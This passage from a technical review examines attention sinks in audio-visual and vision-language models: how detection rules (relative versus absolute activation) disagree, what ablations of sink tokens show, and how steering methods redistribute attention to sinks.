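| video-SALMONN-o1-7B | 21.30 | 7.25 | 3.53 | −0.01 |
| video-SALMONN2+-7B | 4.16 | 2.32 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| video-SALMONN2+-3B | 1.27 | 0.21 | −0.02 | 0.00 |

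This difference is much larger than the one between sinks and random tokens. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, 301 cross-modal sinks restored almost as much as all 603 sinks. The contrast also remained when the sound was removed in a different way, at 3.2 points against 0.6. Jung and colleagues then built a decoding method that favours cross-modal sinks.

The unimodal sinks restored only 0.65 points, while 256 random tokens restored 1.93, so a large value in a sink dimension is evidently not enough to make a token store audio information. The useful sinks are the ones that audio tokens attend to. Attention from audio tokens might also distinguish useful tokens among those that are not sinks. Splitting the random or object tokens by the same score would have tested this, but Jung and colleagues split only the sinks.

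The order of the input may account for part of the gap. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the video tokens for the first stretch of a clip come before any audio tokens, so they cannot hold audio information. If many unimodal sinks are among these early tokens, restoring them could not have any effect, whatever kind of token they were. Comparing cross-modal and unimodal sinks from the same stretch of the clip would control for input order.

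The names also exaggerate the division, because sinks are split by rank and a "cross-modal" sink need not attract most of its attention from the other modality. The median score for video sinks in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B is 0.45, which means 2.6 times as much attention from video as from audio. The middle half of the scores spans 0.34, so a sizeable share of the video sinks labelled "cross-modal" probably still draw more attention from video. In video-SALMONN2+-7B, where the median is 0.84 and the middle half spans only 0.13, nearly all video sinks draw more attention from video.

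The evidence that audio tokens hold visual information is weaker. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the gap shrinks as the selection becomes stricter, and at N = 4 it is 1.45 against 1.27. In the two video-SALMONN2+ models, each clip has only 60 audio tokens, and restoring all of them barely changed the probability of the right answer (0.46 points in the larger model and −0.05 in the smaller).

### Where sound and picture meet

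Jung and colleagues restored all the video tokens in ten consecutive layers at a time in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, and the effect was largest in the middle of the network. This is evidence against the idea that the growing number of sinks reflects merging in stages, because merging should then be strongest in the deep layers, where the count rises most.

Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026), in *From Senses to Decisions*, reached a similar conclusion about the 3-billion-parameter version by blocking attention. Their multiple-choice questions used a cue in one modality to identify a moment in the other, for example by asking what a man says just before he puts on a jacket. Blocking attention between audio and video tokens hurt performance in the early and middle layers. Information from both modalities then passed to the question tokens, and from there to the final token.

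In this model, Suharitdamrong and colleagues found a few video tokens that suddenly attract strong attention at layer 31, near the end. From that layer onward, they stopped the text from attending to any video or audio token, and accuracy went from 42.24% to 42.52%. These late sinks therefore receive attention without supplying anything the answer needs, much like the visual sinks that Kang and colleagues blocked in LLaVA.

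Captioning may work differently. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) tested clips with mismatched sound and picture, and blocked the generated words from attending to the video. Blocking this attention in the deeper layers improved the model's description of the sound, so visual information was still influencing the caption there. Suharitdamrong and colleagues suggest that apparent merging in deep layers may be attention to sinks, but they acknowledge that the model could process captions and multiple-choice answers differently. The improvement also shows an effect on the caption, not just a pattern in the attention weights. But the effect is the picture overriding the sound, which is weak evidence that deep sinks combine the two. Hierarchical merging could still explain the rising count, but it has little direct support.

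### Sinks in audio-visual speech recognition

In *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs*, Anand, Cappellazzo and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-AVSR, which transcribes speech from sound, lip movements or both. Llama-AVSR feeds the output of a speech encoder and a lip-reading encoder to a Llama language model. They report results mainly for Llama 3.2-3B.

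The first token was already a sink in the original language model. After layer 2, a few later tokens also attracted high attention, and Anand and colleagues call these intermediate sinks. They measured attention at several points during fine-tuning and found that the intermediate sinks arise during that training. These sinks form on tokens with little meaning, such as words of the instruction and the markers that open and close the audio and video segments. Anand and colleagues suggest that the model learns to use these tokens because they are present in every training example.

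In one configuration the sinks were at positions 0, 20 and 21. The feed-forward block of layer 2 produced massive activations in the same dimensions at all three positions, and these activations were absent from the last layer. The researchers required a value at least 1,000 times the layer's median, so their small, stable set of sinks is not directly comparable with Jung and colleagues' rising count.

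The hidden states of the intermediate sinks point in nearly the same direction as that of the first token. To test whether this matters, Anand and colleagues changed a token's direction while keeping its length:

$$
h_i\leftarrow\lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{h_0}{\lVert h_0\rVert},
$$

where h₀ is the first token's hidden state. An ordinary token at position 10 became a sink with massive activations. Turning the two intermediate sinks towards a nearby ordinary token removed both properties. This establishes that direction is enough, but the intervention is drastic, because after the norm a token turned in this way looks almost identical to the first token.

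To get rid of intermediate sinks, they added a penalty during fine-tuning. The penalty is

$$
D=\operatorname{mean}_{\,i,\,l}\;\cos^2\theta_{i}^{\,l} ,
$$

where θ is the angle between the hidden states of token i and the first token in layer l. The mean runs over every token after the first and every layer except the first and the last, so training discourages other tokens from pointing in the first token's direction. The penalty removed the intermediate sinks and their massive activations. The table shows its effect on word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken. Compression is the number of encoder vectors averaged into one token.

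| Task | Compression | Standard training | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 4 | 2.62 | 2.61 |
| Sound only | 16 | 4.83 | 3.91 |
| Sound only | 32 | 12.92 | 11.50 |
| Lip reading | 1 | 25.84 | 25.63 |
| Lip reading | 5 | 45.19 | 34.08 |
| Both | 1 for sound, 1 for video | 2.26 | 2.22 |
| Both | 4 for sound, 2 for video | 2.44 | 2.42 |
| Both | 16 for sound, 5 for video | 4.15 | 3.72 |

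The penalty helped most when heavy compression left few tokens to describe the speech. Anand and colleagues interpret this as evidence that intermediate sinks draw attention away from useful tokens. The differences at low compression are too small to mean much, especially since the team tried three penalty strengths and reported the best. The larger gains are harder to dismiss, particularly the 11-point drop in lip-reading error.

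It is less clear that the gains come from freeing attention. Anand and colleagues also tried an existing method that moves attention away from intermediate sinks in selected heads without retraining the model. It lowered the error rate from 12.92% to only 12.81% for heavily compressed sound, and from 4.15% to 4.08% for sound and video together. The penalty acts on every token throughout fine-tuning, so it may improve how the model represents speech in general and remove the sinks as a side effect.

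## Does persistence depend on the model or on the detector?

Kang and colleagues counted the visual sinks in each layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B and described them as persistent, whereas Jung and colleagues counted the sinks in each layer of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and described them as changing. Both teams used the relative-activation rule, so the models could really differ, or the rule may work in one and fail in the other. Suho Yoo, Youngjoon Jang and Joon Son Chung compared this rule with the older absolute-activation rule in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*. Chung also co-wrote Jung and colleagues' study, so the two accounts of sinks in audio-visual models come from the same laboratory.

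### Both rules on the same models

The relative rule compares a token's value in a sink dimension with the rest of that token's own hidden state. The absolute rule compares a token's largest value with the whole layer. For a token with hidden state x, the two conditions are

$$
\text{relative:}\;\; \phi(x)\ge 20,
\qquad
\text{absolute:}\;\; \max_{d}|x_d|>\max\left(100,\;1000\cdot\operatorname{median}_{z\in X}|z|\right),
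$$

where φ(x), the relative score, is the token's largest value in a sink dimension divided by the root mean square of its hidden state, and X contains every value of every token in the layer.

Yoo and colleagues found that in Qwen2.5-Omni, the relative rule flags more tokens in deeper layers, until it flags most of the input. In a video-SALMONN2+ example with 11,140 tokens, it flagged nearly all of them in the final layers. The absolute rule typically flagged one token per layer in Qwen2.5-Omni and only a few in video-SALMONN2+.

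The relative rule flags some tokens that are plainly not sinks. When the question was whether a helicopter was visible, the rule flagged video tokens that showed the helicopter. These tokens had high attention because they were relevant to the question, whereas a sink has high attention whatever the question is. The team gives several such examples but no error rate.

The likely cause is that the sink dimensions of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, 458 and 2570, have high values on most tokens. Yoo and colleagues found that dimension 458 exceeds a magnitude of 6, a common cutoff for outliers, on 87% of tokens, and dimension 2570 does so on 90%. A rule that flags tokens with outsized values in these dimensions will therefore flag many ordinary tokens once those values grow relative to the rest of the hidden state.

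The table compares the token found with the absolute rule to a hypothetical video token whose other entries have a root mean square of 2. The first token's score is calculated from the largest values that Yoo and colleagues list for it.

| Token | Value in dimension 458 | Relative score | Relative rule at 25 | Absolute rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token found by the absolute rule | 19,072 | About 46 | Sink | Sink |
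| Invented video token | 60 | 27 | Sink | Not a sink |

One value is more than 300 times the other, but the scores differ by less than a factor of two.

Keeping only the highest-scoring tokens does not fix the relative rule. Yoo and colleagues' steering method turns the outputs of attention heads towards a sink's value vector. They tested it on two models and four benchmarks, choosing the sink in different ways. Using the token chosen by the absolute rule raised average accuracy in six of the eight comparisons, while using the relative rule's highest-scoring token lowered it in all eight, by as much as 11 points. The highest-scoring token under the relative rule is evidently not reliably the one that the absolute rule finds.

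### What the absolute rule finds

The token that the absolute rule selects is at position 2 of the input, before any video or audio. Zhang and colleagues found the text sink at the same position in InternVL3-8B, which is also built on Qwen2.5, and in that model it is a newline in the system prompt. The two are very probably the same token.

If so, the absolute rule has found the text sink. Its stability across layers shows that the text sink persists in audio-visual models, as it does in text models, but not that visual sinks persist, because the token is not part of the video. The two rules disagree so sharply partly because they detect different things.

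Taken at face value, the absolute rule implies that Qwen2.5-Omni-7B usually has no visual sinks. That is plausible, since visual sinks hold only 2% of the attention on the image in InternVL3-8B. But the rule can also miss sinks. Its cutoff rises with the median, so in a layer where the median magnitude is 1.3, a value of 1,200 does not count. It also misses sinks that need no massive activation, like the one Ngnawé and colleagues found in Pixtral-12B.

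Neither rule measures attention, and a large activation is only indirect evidence that a token attracts it. Suharitdamrong and colleagues examined attention in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and saw a few video tokens become strong sinks at layer 31. Visual sinks can therefore form late in audio-visual models, but the ones they saw were far fewer than a majority of the input.

### One threshold, two hidden sizes

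Yoo and colleagues also checked whether a stricter threshold would fix the relative rule, by measuring the average proportion of input tokens it flagged on four audio-visual benchmarks. At a threshold of 20, the rule flagged 24.5% to 33.3% of tokens in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. At 30, it still flagged 6.0% to 8.3% in that model, but only 0.03% to 0.13% in the 3B version. They concluded that a threshold suited to one model size does not carry over to another.

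Much of this gap may come from how the score scales with hidden size. The squared score divided by the hidden size is the share of a token's squared length that lies in one sink dimension. The hidden size is 3,584 in the 7B model and 2,048 in the 3B model, so the same threshold corresponds to a much larger share in the 3B model. The third column below gives this share, calculated here from the hidden sizes rather than reported by Yoo and colleagues, and the rows are sorted by it.

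| Model | Threshold | Share of squared length required | Tokens flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 20 | 11.2% | 24.5–33.3% |
| 7B | 25 | 17.4% | 11.4–16.4% |
| 3B | 20 | 19.5% | 10.0–15.3% |
| 7B | 30 | 25.1% | 6.0–8.3% |
| 3B | 25 | 30.5% | 1.3–2.5% |
| 3B | 30 | 43.9% | 0.03–0.13% |

In this order, the proportion of flagged tokens falls steadily, even though the rows alternate between the two models. The models look quite similar when the same share of tokens is flagged, although they look very different at the same threshold. Six rows cannot establish that the models follow one curve, but they give little reason to think sinks work differently in the larger model.

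Jung and colleagues used a threshold of 25 for their 7B models and 20 for their 3B models. These correspond to shares of 17.4% and 19.5%, so the two thresholds are nearly equivalent. The rule still flags at least a tenth of all tokens in both sizes, so the sinks it identifies are not rare.

A loose threshold also cannot explain why Qwen2.5-Omni appears to have so many more sinks than LLaVA. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose hidden size is 4,096, a threshold of 20 requires a share of 9.8%. The equivalent threshold in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B would be 18.7, which would flag more tokens than 20 does. Yet Choi and colleagues, using somewhat different rules, counted only about ten visual sinks among LLaVA's 576 image tokens. The hidden states of the two models therefore differ. The detector's error is in classifying a token as an attention sink because it has a large share in a sink dimension.

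### Disabling the sink dimensions

If the tokens selected by the relative rule were sinks like the text sink, the model should depend on their large values in the same way. Yoo and colleagues tested this by disabling the sink dimensions on different groups of tokens. They used AVHBench, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions that test whether a model confuses its visual and audio inputs.

| Tokens with sink dimensions disabled | Overall | Questions about the picture | Questions about the sound | Whether the two match |
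|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.60 | 82.31 | 82.58 | 51.71 |
| Every token in the input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The token from the absolute rule | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One random token from the relative rule | 69.87 | 80.02 | 78.95 | 52.67 |
| All tokens from the relative rule except the absolute rule's token | 71.06 | 78.96 | 82.14 | 52.77 |

Guessing would score about 50% on such questions, so a score of zero probably means that the model no longer produced usable answers. Disabling two dimensions of one token was enough to cause this. Disabling the same dimensions on all the other flagged tokens lowered the overall score by only half a point. Disabling them on one random flagged token lowered it more than disabling them on all of them. That makes no sense as a real effect, which suggests that differences of a point or two are noise.

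This is strong evidence that the large values on most flagged tokens do not have the same role as the text sink's values. It is not evidence that the text sink's values hold information. In a text model, Sun and colleagues avoided such damage by replacing the values with their averages instead of zeros. Yoo and colleagues did not report this control.

The result is also compatible with Jung and colleagues' finding that some of these tokens hold information about the other modality. Jung and colleagues restored all 3,584 dimensions of a token's hidden state, whereas this ablation removed two. The remaining dimensions of a video token can hold information about the sound, so restoring the token can make the right answer more likely whether or not it is an attention sink.

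### Removing the text sink's pull

Yoo and colleagues then edited the sink's key without changing its hidden state. They again used the absolute rule to identify the sink, then set its key's largest dimensions to zero. Zeroing one dimension removed most of the attention to the sink across layers. The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks of questions about video with sound.

| Key dimensions set to zero | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, AVUT | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, DailyOmni | video-SALMONN2+-3B, AVUT | video-SALMONN2+-3B, DailyOmni |
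|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.79 | 54.14 | 56.73 | 51.71 |
| Largest 1 | 61.31 | 48.62 | 51.07 | 37.76 |
| Largest 5 | 59.94 | 47.28 | 40.16 | 25.98 |
| Largest 10 | 58.87 | 45.45 | 37.82 | 25.90 |

This is compatible with the result of Zhang and colleagues, whose key edit to visual sinks barely changed the answers in four vision-language models. Their edit left the text sink in place, and the text sink received most of the attention that the visual sinks lost. Zeroing the text sink's key removes the place where surplus attention normally goes.

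Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to the text sink, 20% to a visual sink and 20% to tokens with real content. These numbers are invented. If one sink disappears, softmax divides the remaining weights by their sum:

| Sink removed | Text sink | Visual sink | Content | Growth of the content's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | – |
| Visual sink | 0.75 | – | 0.25 | 1.25 times |
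| Text sink | – | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.5 times |

A head that previously contributed little now adds two and a half times as much unwanted content to every token, and the same happens in many heads and layers. The increase is larger in a model without visual sinks to absorb part of the attention. *Beyond the Sink Token* (2026) points out that editing only the sink's score leaves the ratios among the other tokens unchanged. The damage in a given layer therefore comes from the total weight on content tokens, not from a change in how that weight is divided among them.

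Yoo and colleagues take the loss of accuracy as a sign that sink keys carry meaningful information. The experiment supports the weaker conclusion that the model needs a token with this kind of key. The text sink's key can meet that need even if it is constant, and *Beyond the Sink Token* found that it is identical across inputs in the models it covers, because the sink is a fixed token of the prompt template. Zeroing the largest key dimension of an ordinary token would have been a useful control, but Yoo and colleagues did not report doing so.

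Editing the key did far less damage than disabling the sink dimensions of the hidden state. One likely reason is that disabling those dimensions also changes the token's value vector. The token's massive activation normally causes root-mean-square normalization to shrink its other entries, which keeps the value vector tiny. Without that activation, any head that still attends to the token receives a large vector instead of almost nothing.

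### What else differs between the studies

Even with a perfect detector, the two layer counts would be hard to compare.

| | Kang and colleagues | Jung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model with published layer counts | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B |
| Origin of the language model | LLaMA2 | Qwen2.5 |
| Input | One image and a question | Video, sound and a question |
| Typical number of image, video and audio tokens | 576 | 1,440 video and 249 audio |
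| Threshold | 20 | 25 |
| Share of squared length required | 9.8% | 17.4% |
| What the plot counts | Visual sinks | All sinks |

A longer input can contain more sinks, but length does not directly raise the relative score, which depends only on a token's own hidden state. The higher threshold should have lowered Jung and colleagues' count, so it is unlikely to explain their result. The main remaining candidate explanations are the language model, its training, and the addition of video and sound.

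Persistence may well depend on the language model, because the layers in which visual sinks appear differ even between models that take in only still images. Zhang and colleagues defined sinks by attention, so their results do not depend on either activation rule. Those results include the late start in models built on Qwen3 and the alternation between layer types in Gemma-4. They also found that one image token in Pixtral-12B is a sink in every layer but the first few, and still receives a third of the attention on the image in the last layer. In InternVL3.5-2B, one image token receives about 150 times an even share of the attention at layer 7 but is no longer a sink at layer 8.

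Vision-language models therefore do not all form visual attention sinks early or keep them through the last layer. Part of the variation between layers is real and can occur without sound.

Qwen2-VL-7B, which is on Kang and colleagues' list of models, is a better comparison for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B than LLaVA is, because it has the same hidden size and the same two sink dimensions but takes in images without sound. If the relative rule also flags most of its tokens in deep layers, the rising count comes from the Qwen language models and has little to do with combining sound and images. Kang and colleagues did not publish layer counts for Qwen2-VL-7B.

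### Equal counts can hide different tokens

Both teams describe which tokens are sinks, but they published only how many there are. Suppose an input has eight tokens, and a detector finds tokens 2, 5 and 7 in an early layer. A later layer could look like any of these:

| Sinks in the later layer | Count, early to late | Overlap | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 7 | 3 to 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1, 4, 8 | 3 to 3 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
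| 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8 | 3 to 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1, 3, 4, 6, 7, 8 | 3 to 6 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

The count stays the same in the first two cases and doubles in the last two, however many of the early sinks remain.

The missing measure is the overlap between the sets. For the sinks A of one layer and B of a later layer, the overlap and the retention are

$$
J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|},\qquad R(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A|}.
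$$

Overlap, also called the Jaccard index, is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either. It falls when sinks disappear or new ones appear. Retention is the proportion of early sinks that remain, so it measures persistence more directly.

Overlap and retention both need to be compared with chance when the sets of flagged tokens are large. If a rule flags a random 90% of tokens in each of two layers, the expected overlap is about 0.82 and the expected retention is 0.90. If a rule flags that many tokens in the deep layers of Qwen2.5-Omni, a high value of either measure there would be very little evidence that sinks persist.

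To choose their global sinks, Jung and colleagues counted how many layers flag each token, so they already have data on which layers those are. Publishing it would show whether tokens stay flagged once they cross the threshold or move in and out of the set.

### Attention that ignores the question in early and late layers

Song and Yoo (2026), in *SAGE*, did measure overlap between sets of tokens, but across questions rather than layers. This Yoo is YoungJoon Yoo, who was not involved in the audio-visual comparison. For each layer of a vision-language model, they took the 5% of image tokens with the most attention and compared the sets for different questions about the same image. They report high overlap in early and late layers, where attention falls on the same few regions whatever the question. In the middle layers, attention depends on the question. In one photograph, it moves to the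 menu board for a question about the price of an espresso and to the wall clock for a question about the time.

The claim that visual sinks persist throughout LLaVA-1.5-7B can be true even if overlap is low in the middle layers. In that model, 5% of the image tokens is about 29 tokens, roughly three times the number of visual sinks. Suppose ten sinks are in the top 29 for both questions and the other 19 tokens are entirely different. The overlap is then 10/48, or 0.21, even though every sink has persisted. Low overlap in the middle layers shows that attention to other tokens has changed. High overlap in the early and late layers does not show that those layers share the same sinks, because each comparison is between two questions at a single layer.

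Song and Yoo also used a second diagnostic. They stacked the attention scores for many questions and generation steps into a matrix, with one column per image token, and calculated

$$
\rho_1=\frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sum_j\sigma_j^2},
$$

where the σ are the matrix's singular values and σ₁ is the largest. The ratio is 1 if every row has the same pattern apart from its scale. Across layers, it correlated strongly with the overlap between questions, at 0.89 to 0.94 in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL. This is weak confirmation, because both measures come from the same attention scores and both rise when the rows resemble one another.

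Their method, Sink-Aware Guided Emphasis, steers attention towards a region of the image without retraining the model. A separate vision model first scores the patches, and the highest-scoring ones form the region. CLIP scores them by similarity to the question, while the two alternatives, ViT and DINOv3, pick out prominent parts of the image without using the question. In a chosen decoder layer, the method then changes the attention score of each image token:

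$$
a'_i=\begin{cases}a_i+5 & \text{if token } i \text{ is in the region}\\ a_i-2 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}
$$

The method lowers the score of every image token outside the region, which multiplies the weight of a token inside the region, relative to one outside it, by e⁷, or about 1,100. That is enough to overcome most sinks outside the region, but the method does not identify sinks and would strengthen one inside the region.

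In their main results, Song and Yoo picked the best layer separately for each benchmark and describe these scores as an upper bound. In a fairer test on LLaVA-1.5-7B, they used layer 24 throughout, which they chose using the two diagnostics before running any benchmark. As a control, they replaced the region with a random set of tokens of the same size.

| Benchmark | Unaltered model | Guided region | Random region |
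|---|---|---|---|
| TextVQA (reading text in images) | 44.0 | 54.6 | 43.1 |
| GQA (objects and their relations) | 57.1 | 62.3 | 57.0 |
| POPE (whether an object is present) | 72.7 | 73.1 | 72.1 |
| ScienceQA | 68.1 | 68.6 | 68.0 |
| MMVP (pairs of similar images) | 35.6 | 35.7 | 35.2 |

The control is convincing evidence that the region's content matters, but the size of the gains is less certain. Kang and colleagues measured 62.0 on GQA for the unaltered LLaVA-1.5-7B, almost the same as the steered score here, so the method may partly be making up for a weaker set-up. Song and Yoo report smaller gains of 2.6 points on GQA and 1.6 on TextVQA, using one fixed layer in each of four model families.

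The choice of layer 24 also fits poorly with their account. It had the weakest invariance of the layers they examined, but it is about three quarters of the way through a 32-layer model, closer to the late layers than to the middle. In their account, early and late layers share the same problem, yet steering two layers at once gave very different results for each. On TextVQA, accuracy averaged 19.2% for pairs of very early layers, 62.0% for pairs of middle layers and 62.4% for pairs of final layers.

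Song and Yoo acknowledge that they did not explain why the pattern arises or test whether suppressing sink tokens specifically would help. Their study supports looking at each layer separately. It shows that question-independent attention can vary with depth in a model without sound, but not that individual sinks vanish in the middle layers and return later.

### A paired experiment

The cleanest test would compare Qwen2.5-Omni-7B with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model that Jung and colleagues describe as Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's backbone. The two have the same sink dimensions, so comparing them removes most of the difference between language models. Running the same tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B would connect the results to the original finding.

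All three models would receive the same photographs, each with several unrelated questions. The two Qwen models would then receive the same video frames. Qwen2.5-Omni would receive each video once with its soundtrack and once with silence of equal length, so the number of tokens stays the same.

The main detector should use attention, counting a token as a sink in a layer if it receives many times an even share of attention for every question. Experimenters could also run the two activation rules, setting the relative rule's threshold to √(sD), where D is the model's hidden size and s is a share of squared length that stays the same across models. They would then report retention and overlap for every pair of layers, along with the values expected by chance.

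If the relative rule's count rises in Qwen2.5-VL on a single photograph, sound and video are not the cause of the rise. If the tokens that draw attention stay the same while that count rises, the reported instability comes from the detector. Jung and colleagues' explanation would gain support if those tokens changed between layers with the soundtrack but not with silence. Based on the evidence about the sink dimensions, the count will probably rise in Qwen2.5-VL, but that evidence is little help in predicting whether the tokens that draw attention would stay the same.

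## Steering: what happens when attention to sinks is moved or strengthened

A steering method can find sinks again in every layer before changing how much attention they receive, so it does not need them to persist. If sinks only absorb surplus attention, the method can move that attention to the rest of the image. If they hold a summary of the scene or the sound, strengthening them may work better. Both approaches have raised scores, usually by no more than a few points.

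### Visual Attention Redistribution

Kang and colleagues built Visual Attention Redistribution on their finding that blocking visual sinks does little harm. The method needs no training. In every layer except the last, it handles each text token and each attention head separately, in four steps:

1. The relative-activation rule flags the sinks among both text and image tokens.
2. The method discards heads that give the image less than 0.2 of their attention. For each remaining head, it computes the share of the image's attention that falls on tokens other than sinks, and keeps the head if this share is high enough.
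3. In the heads it keeps, it takes 60% of the weight from every sink.
4. It gives this budget to the other image tokens in proportion to the weight they already have.

For one text token in one head, let α_j be the weight on token j, S the set of all sinks, I the set of image tokens, and V the image tokens that are not sinks. Then

$$
r=\frac{\sum_{j\in V}\alpha_j}{\sum_{j\in I}\alpha_j},\qquad
\Omega=0.6\sum_{j\in S}\alpha_j,\qquad
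\alpha'_j=\begin{cases}0.4\,\alpha_j & j\in S\\[2pt] \alpha_j\left(1+\dfrac{\Omega}{\sum_{m\in V}\alpha_m}\right) & j\in V\\[2pt] \alpha_j & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}
$$

A head qualifies if its ratio r is high enough, and Ω is the budget. Kang and colleagues set the minimum r at 0.8 for general questions, 0.5 for hallucination tests and 0.9 for tests of visual detail and spatial relations. The selection changes from word to word. More heads qualify for "Sub", the first piece of the name "Subway" on a sign, than for "in", which the model can produce without using the image.

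Here is the calculation for one head with invented weights:

| Token | Weight before | Change | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text sink | 0.40 | −0.24 | 0.16 |
| Visual sink | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.02 |
| First ordinary image token | 0.20 | +0.135 | 0.335 |
| Second ordinary image token | 0.20 | +0.135 | 0.335 |
| Other text | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |

Image tokens receive 0.45 of the head's attention, including 0.40 on ordinary tokens, so r is 0.40/0.45 = 0.89. The head qualifies under the settings for general questions and hallucination tests, but not under the strictest setting. The budget is 0.27, of which the text sink contributes 0.24.

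Although visual sinks inspired the method, most of the attention it moves probably comes from the text sink. With a threshold of 0.8, visual sinks can hold at most a fifth of a selected head's attention on the image, whereas the text sink can hold up to 0.8 of the head's total attention. The method does not change heads whose image attention goes mostly to visual sinks.

Results improved on all 16 tests for all six models. The table shows some of them, before and after.

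| Test | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2-VL-7B | InternVL2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GQA | 62.0 → 63.5 | 64.5 → 64.7 | 63.2 → 63.5 |
| VizWiz (photographs taken by blind people) | 50.0 → 53.7 | 65.4 → 67.7 | 63.0 → 65.1 |
| TextVQA | 58.2 → 58.6 | 84.3 → 84.9 | 77.3 → 78.0 |
| MM-Vet (questions that combine several skills) | 31.1 → 33.7 | 63.2 → 63.5 | 60.0 → 61.2 |
| POPE | 84.8 → 85.9 | 87.5 → 88.2 | 87.8 → 88.6 |
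| Captions naming an absent object (lower is better) | 45.0 → 43.2 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 32.4 → 31.8 |

Across the nine general benchmarks scored out of 100, the average gain was 1.6 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 1.0 for InternVL2-8B and 0.7 for Qwen2-VL-7B. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on MMVP rose from 3.3% to 9.3%, but both scores are below the 25% or so expected from guessing, since MMVP gives credit only when both answers in a pair are right. Kang and colleagues chose their settings on a random 10% of the samples from some of these benchmarks, then reported results on all the samples. That overlap is unlikely to explain the gains, because a range of settings improved the scores.

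### Why redistribution fails in every head at once

When Kang and colleagues redistributed attention in all heads instead of only the selected ones, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored zero on POPE, MME and MM-Vet because it could no longer produce answers. They attribute this to damage in heads whose function is unrelated to the image.

Suppose an idle head puts 0.90 of its weight on the text sink, 0.02 on ordinary image tokens and 0.08 on other text. The formula gives a budget of 0.54, so the weight on ordinary image tokens grows from 0.02 to 0.56, a factor of 28. In the selected head above, it grows by a factor of only 1.7. The idle head, which previously added almost nothing to the text token, would now add a strong mixture of image content.

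The requirement of 0.2 on the image alone would exclude this head. The ablation is therefore good evidence for sparing heads that ignore the image, but weaker evidence for the ratio r, the part of the selection that uses visual sinks. Kang and colleagues also blocked attention to the image in the selected heads, and POPE performance fell more than when they blocked it in random heads. Blocking it in the unselected heads made little difference. The selected heads matter for reading the image, though this too may partly reflect the 0.2 requirement.

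Another ablation varied which tokens received the budget. Giving it only to text tokens cut POPE accuracy from 84.8% to 70.0%. Accuracy was 85.3% when text and image tokens shared it and 85.9% when image tokens received all of it. On MM-Vet, the scores for those two settings were 33.5 and 33.7. Neither ablation tests the two sources of the budget, the text sink and the visual sinks, separately.

### Forcing the freed attention onto the image

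Zhang and colleagues tried a related transfer and found no improvement. Their key edit lets the attention freed from visual sinks return to the text sink, but in this test they spread it over the remaining image tokens, again in proportion to existing weights. They tried this in all heads, and separately in only the heads that gave more than half their attention to the image.

Attention to the object in question rose by up to 2.6 times in Qwen3-VL-8B and doubled or tripled in InternVL3.5-8B. Accuracy stayed flat in both models under both variants, although the intervention changed 3% to 11% of answers. The KL divergence was 0.01 to 0.09, well above that of the key edit.

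The rise in attention is about as large as simple arithmetic predicts. If visual sinks hold a share s of the attention on the image, spreading all of it proportionally multiplies the weight of every other image token by

$$
\frac{1}{1-s}.
$$

Visual sinks hold 66% of the image's attention at the strongest layer of Qwen3-VL-8B, which gives a factor of 2.9.

| | Visual Attention Redistribution | Forced redistribution |
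|---|---|---|
| Source of the attention | Text sinks and visual sinks | Visual sinks |
| Heads | Those that attend to the image but little to its sinks | All, or those with over half their attention on the image |
| Stage | Reading the prompt and writing the answer | Reading the prompt |
| Models | Six, including LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B | Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B |
| Test material | 16 tests of several kinds | Questions about small objects |

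The source of the attention may matter less than it seems, because text and visual sinks have similar, very short value vectors in the models Zhang and colleagues tested.

The more important difference is probably which heads change. The factor 1/(1 − s) is large only in heads dominated by visual sinks. If sinks receive 80% of a head's image attention, attention to ordinary tokens grows fivefold, but if they receive 5%, it grows by only about 5%. Zhang and colleagues found that heads with about 80% of their image attention on sinks gave the object only a tenth of an even share, while heads with less than half on sinks gave it 10 to 30 times an even share. Forced redistribution thus acts most strongly on heads that barely attend to the object, while Kang and colleagues' method acts on heads that are more likely to attend to it. Visual sinks receive little attention in those heads, so the attention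 to be redistributed has to come from the text sink.

V-star has only 191 questions, which is another reason for caution. A gain of 0.7 points, the average gain for Qwen2-VL-7B, would be one or two more correct answers. The flat result doesn't rule out an improvement that small, but it makes a large one unlikely, even though attention to the object more than doubled.

The restriction to the prompt matters less for a one-letter answer than for a long caption, because the model predicts the letter from the prompt's last token. The type of question could matter more. If the encoder has blurred a small object, giving its tokens more weight will not restore the detail. Extra attention can help in other settings. Song and Yoo found that Sink-Aware Guided Emphasis improved LLaVA-1.5-7B when applied to a relevant region but not when applied to a random one.

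The two results are therefore compatible. Strengthening heads that already read the image seems to help a little, while returning the visual sinks' attention to the rest of the image does not. The second result counts against the idea that visual sinks harm answers by taking attention that the object needs. One could test this explanation directly by running Kang and colleagues' method twice on the same model, taking attention only from the text sink in one run and only from the visual sinks in the other.

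### A learned gate for each layer

A sweep by Choi and colleagues suggested that the best balance between sinks that form in the encoder and other image tokens depends on the task and the layer, so they trained a small network to choose the balance for each input. They call it Layer-wise Sink Gating.

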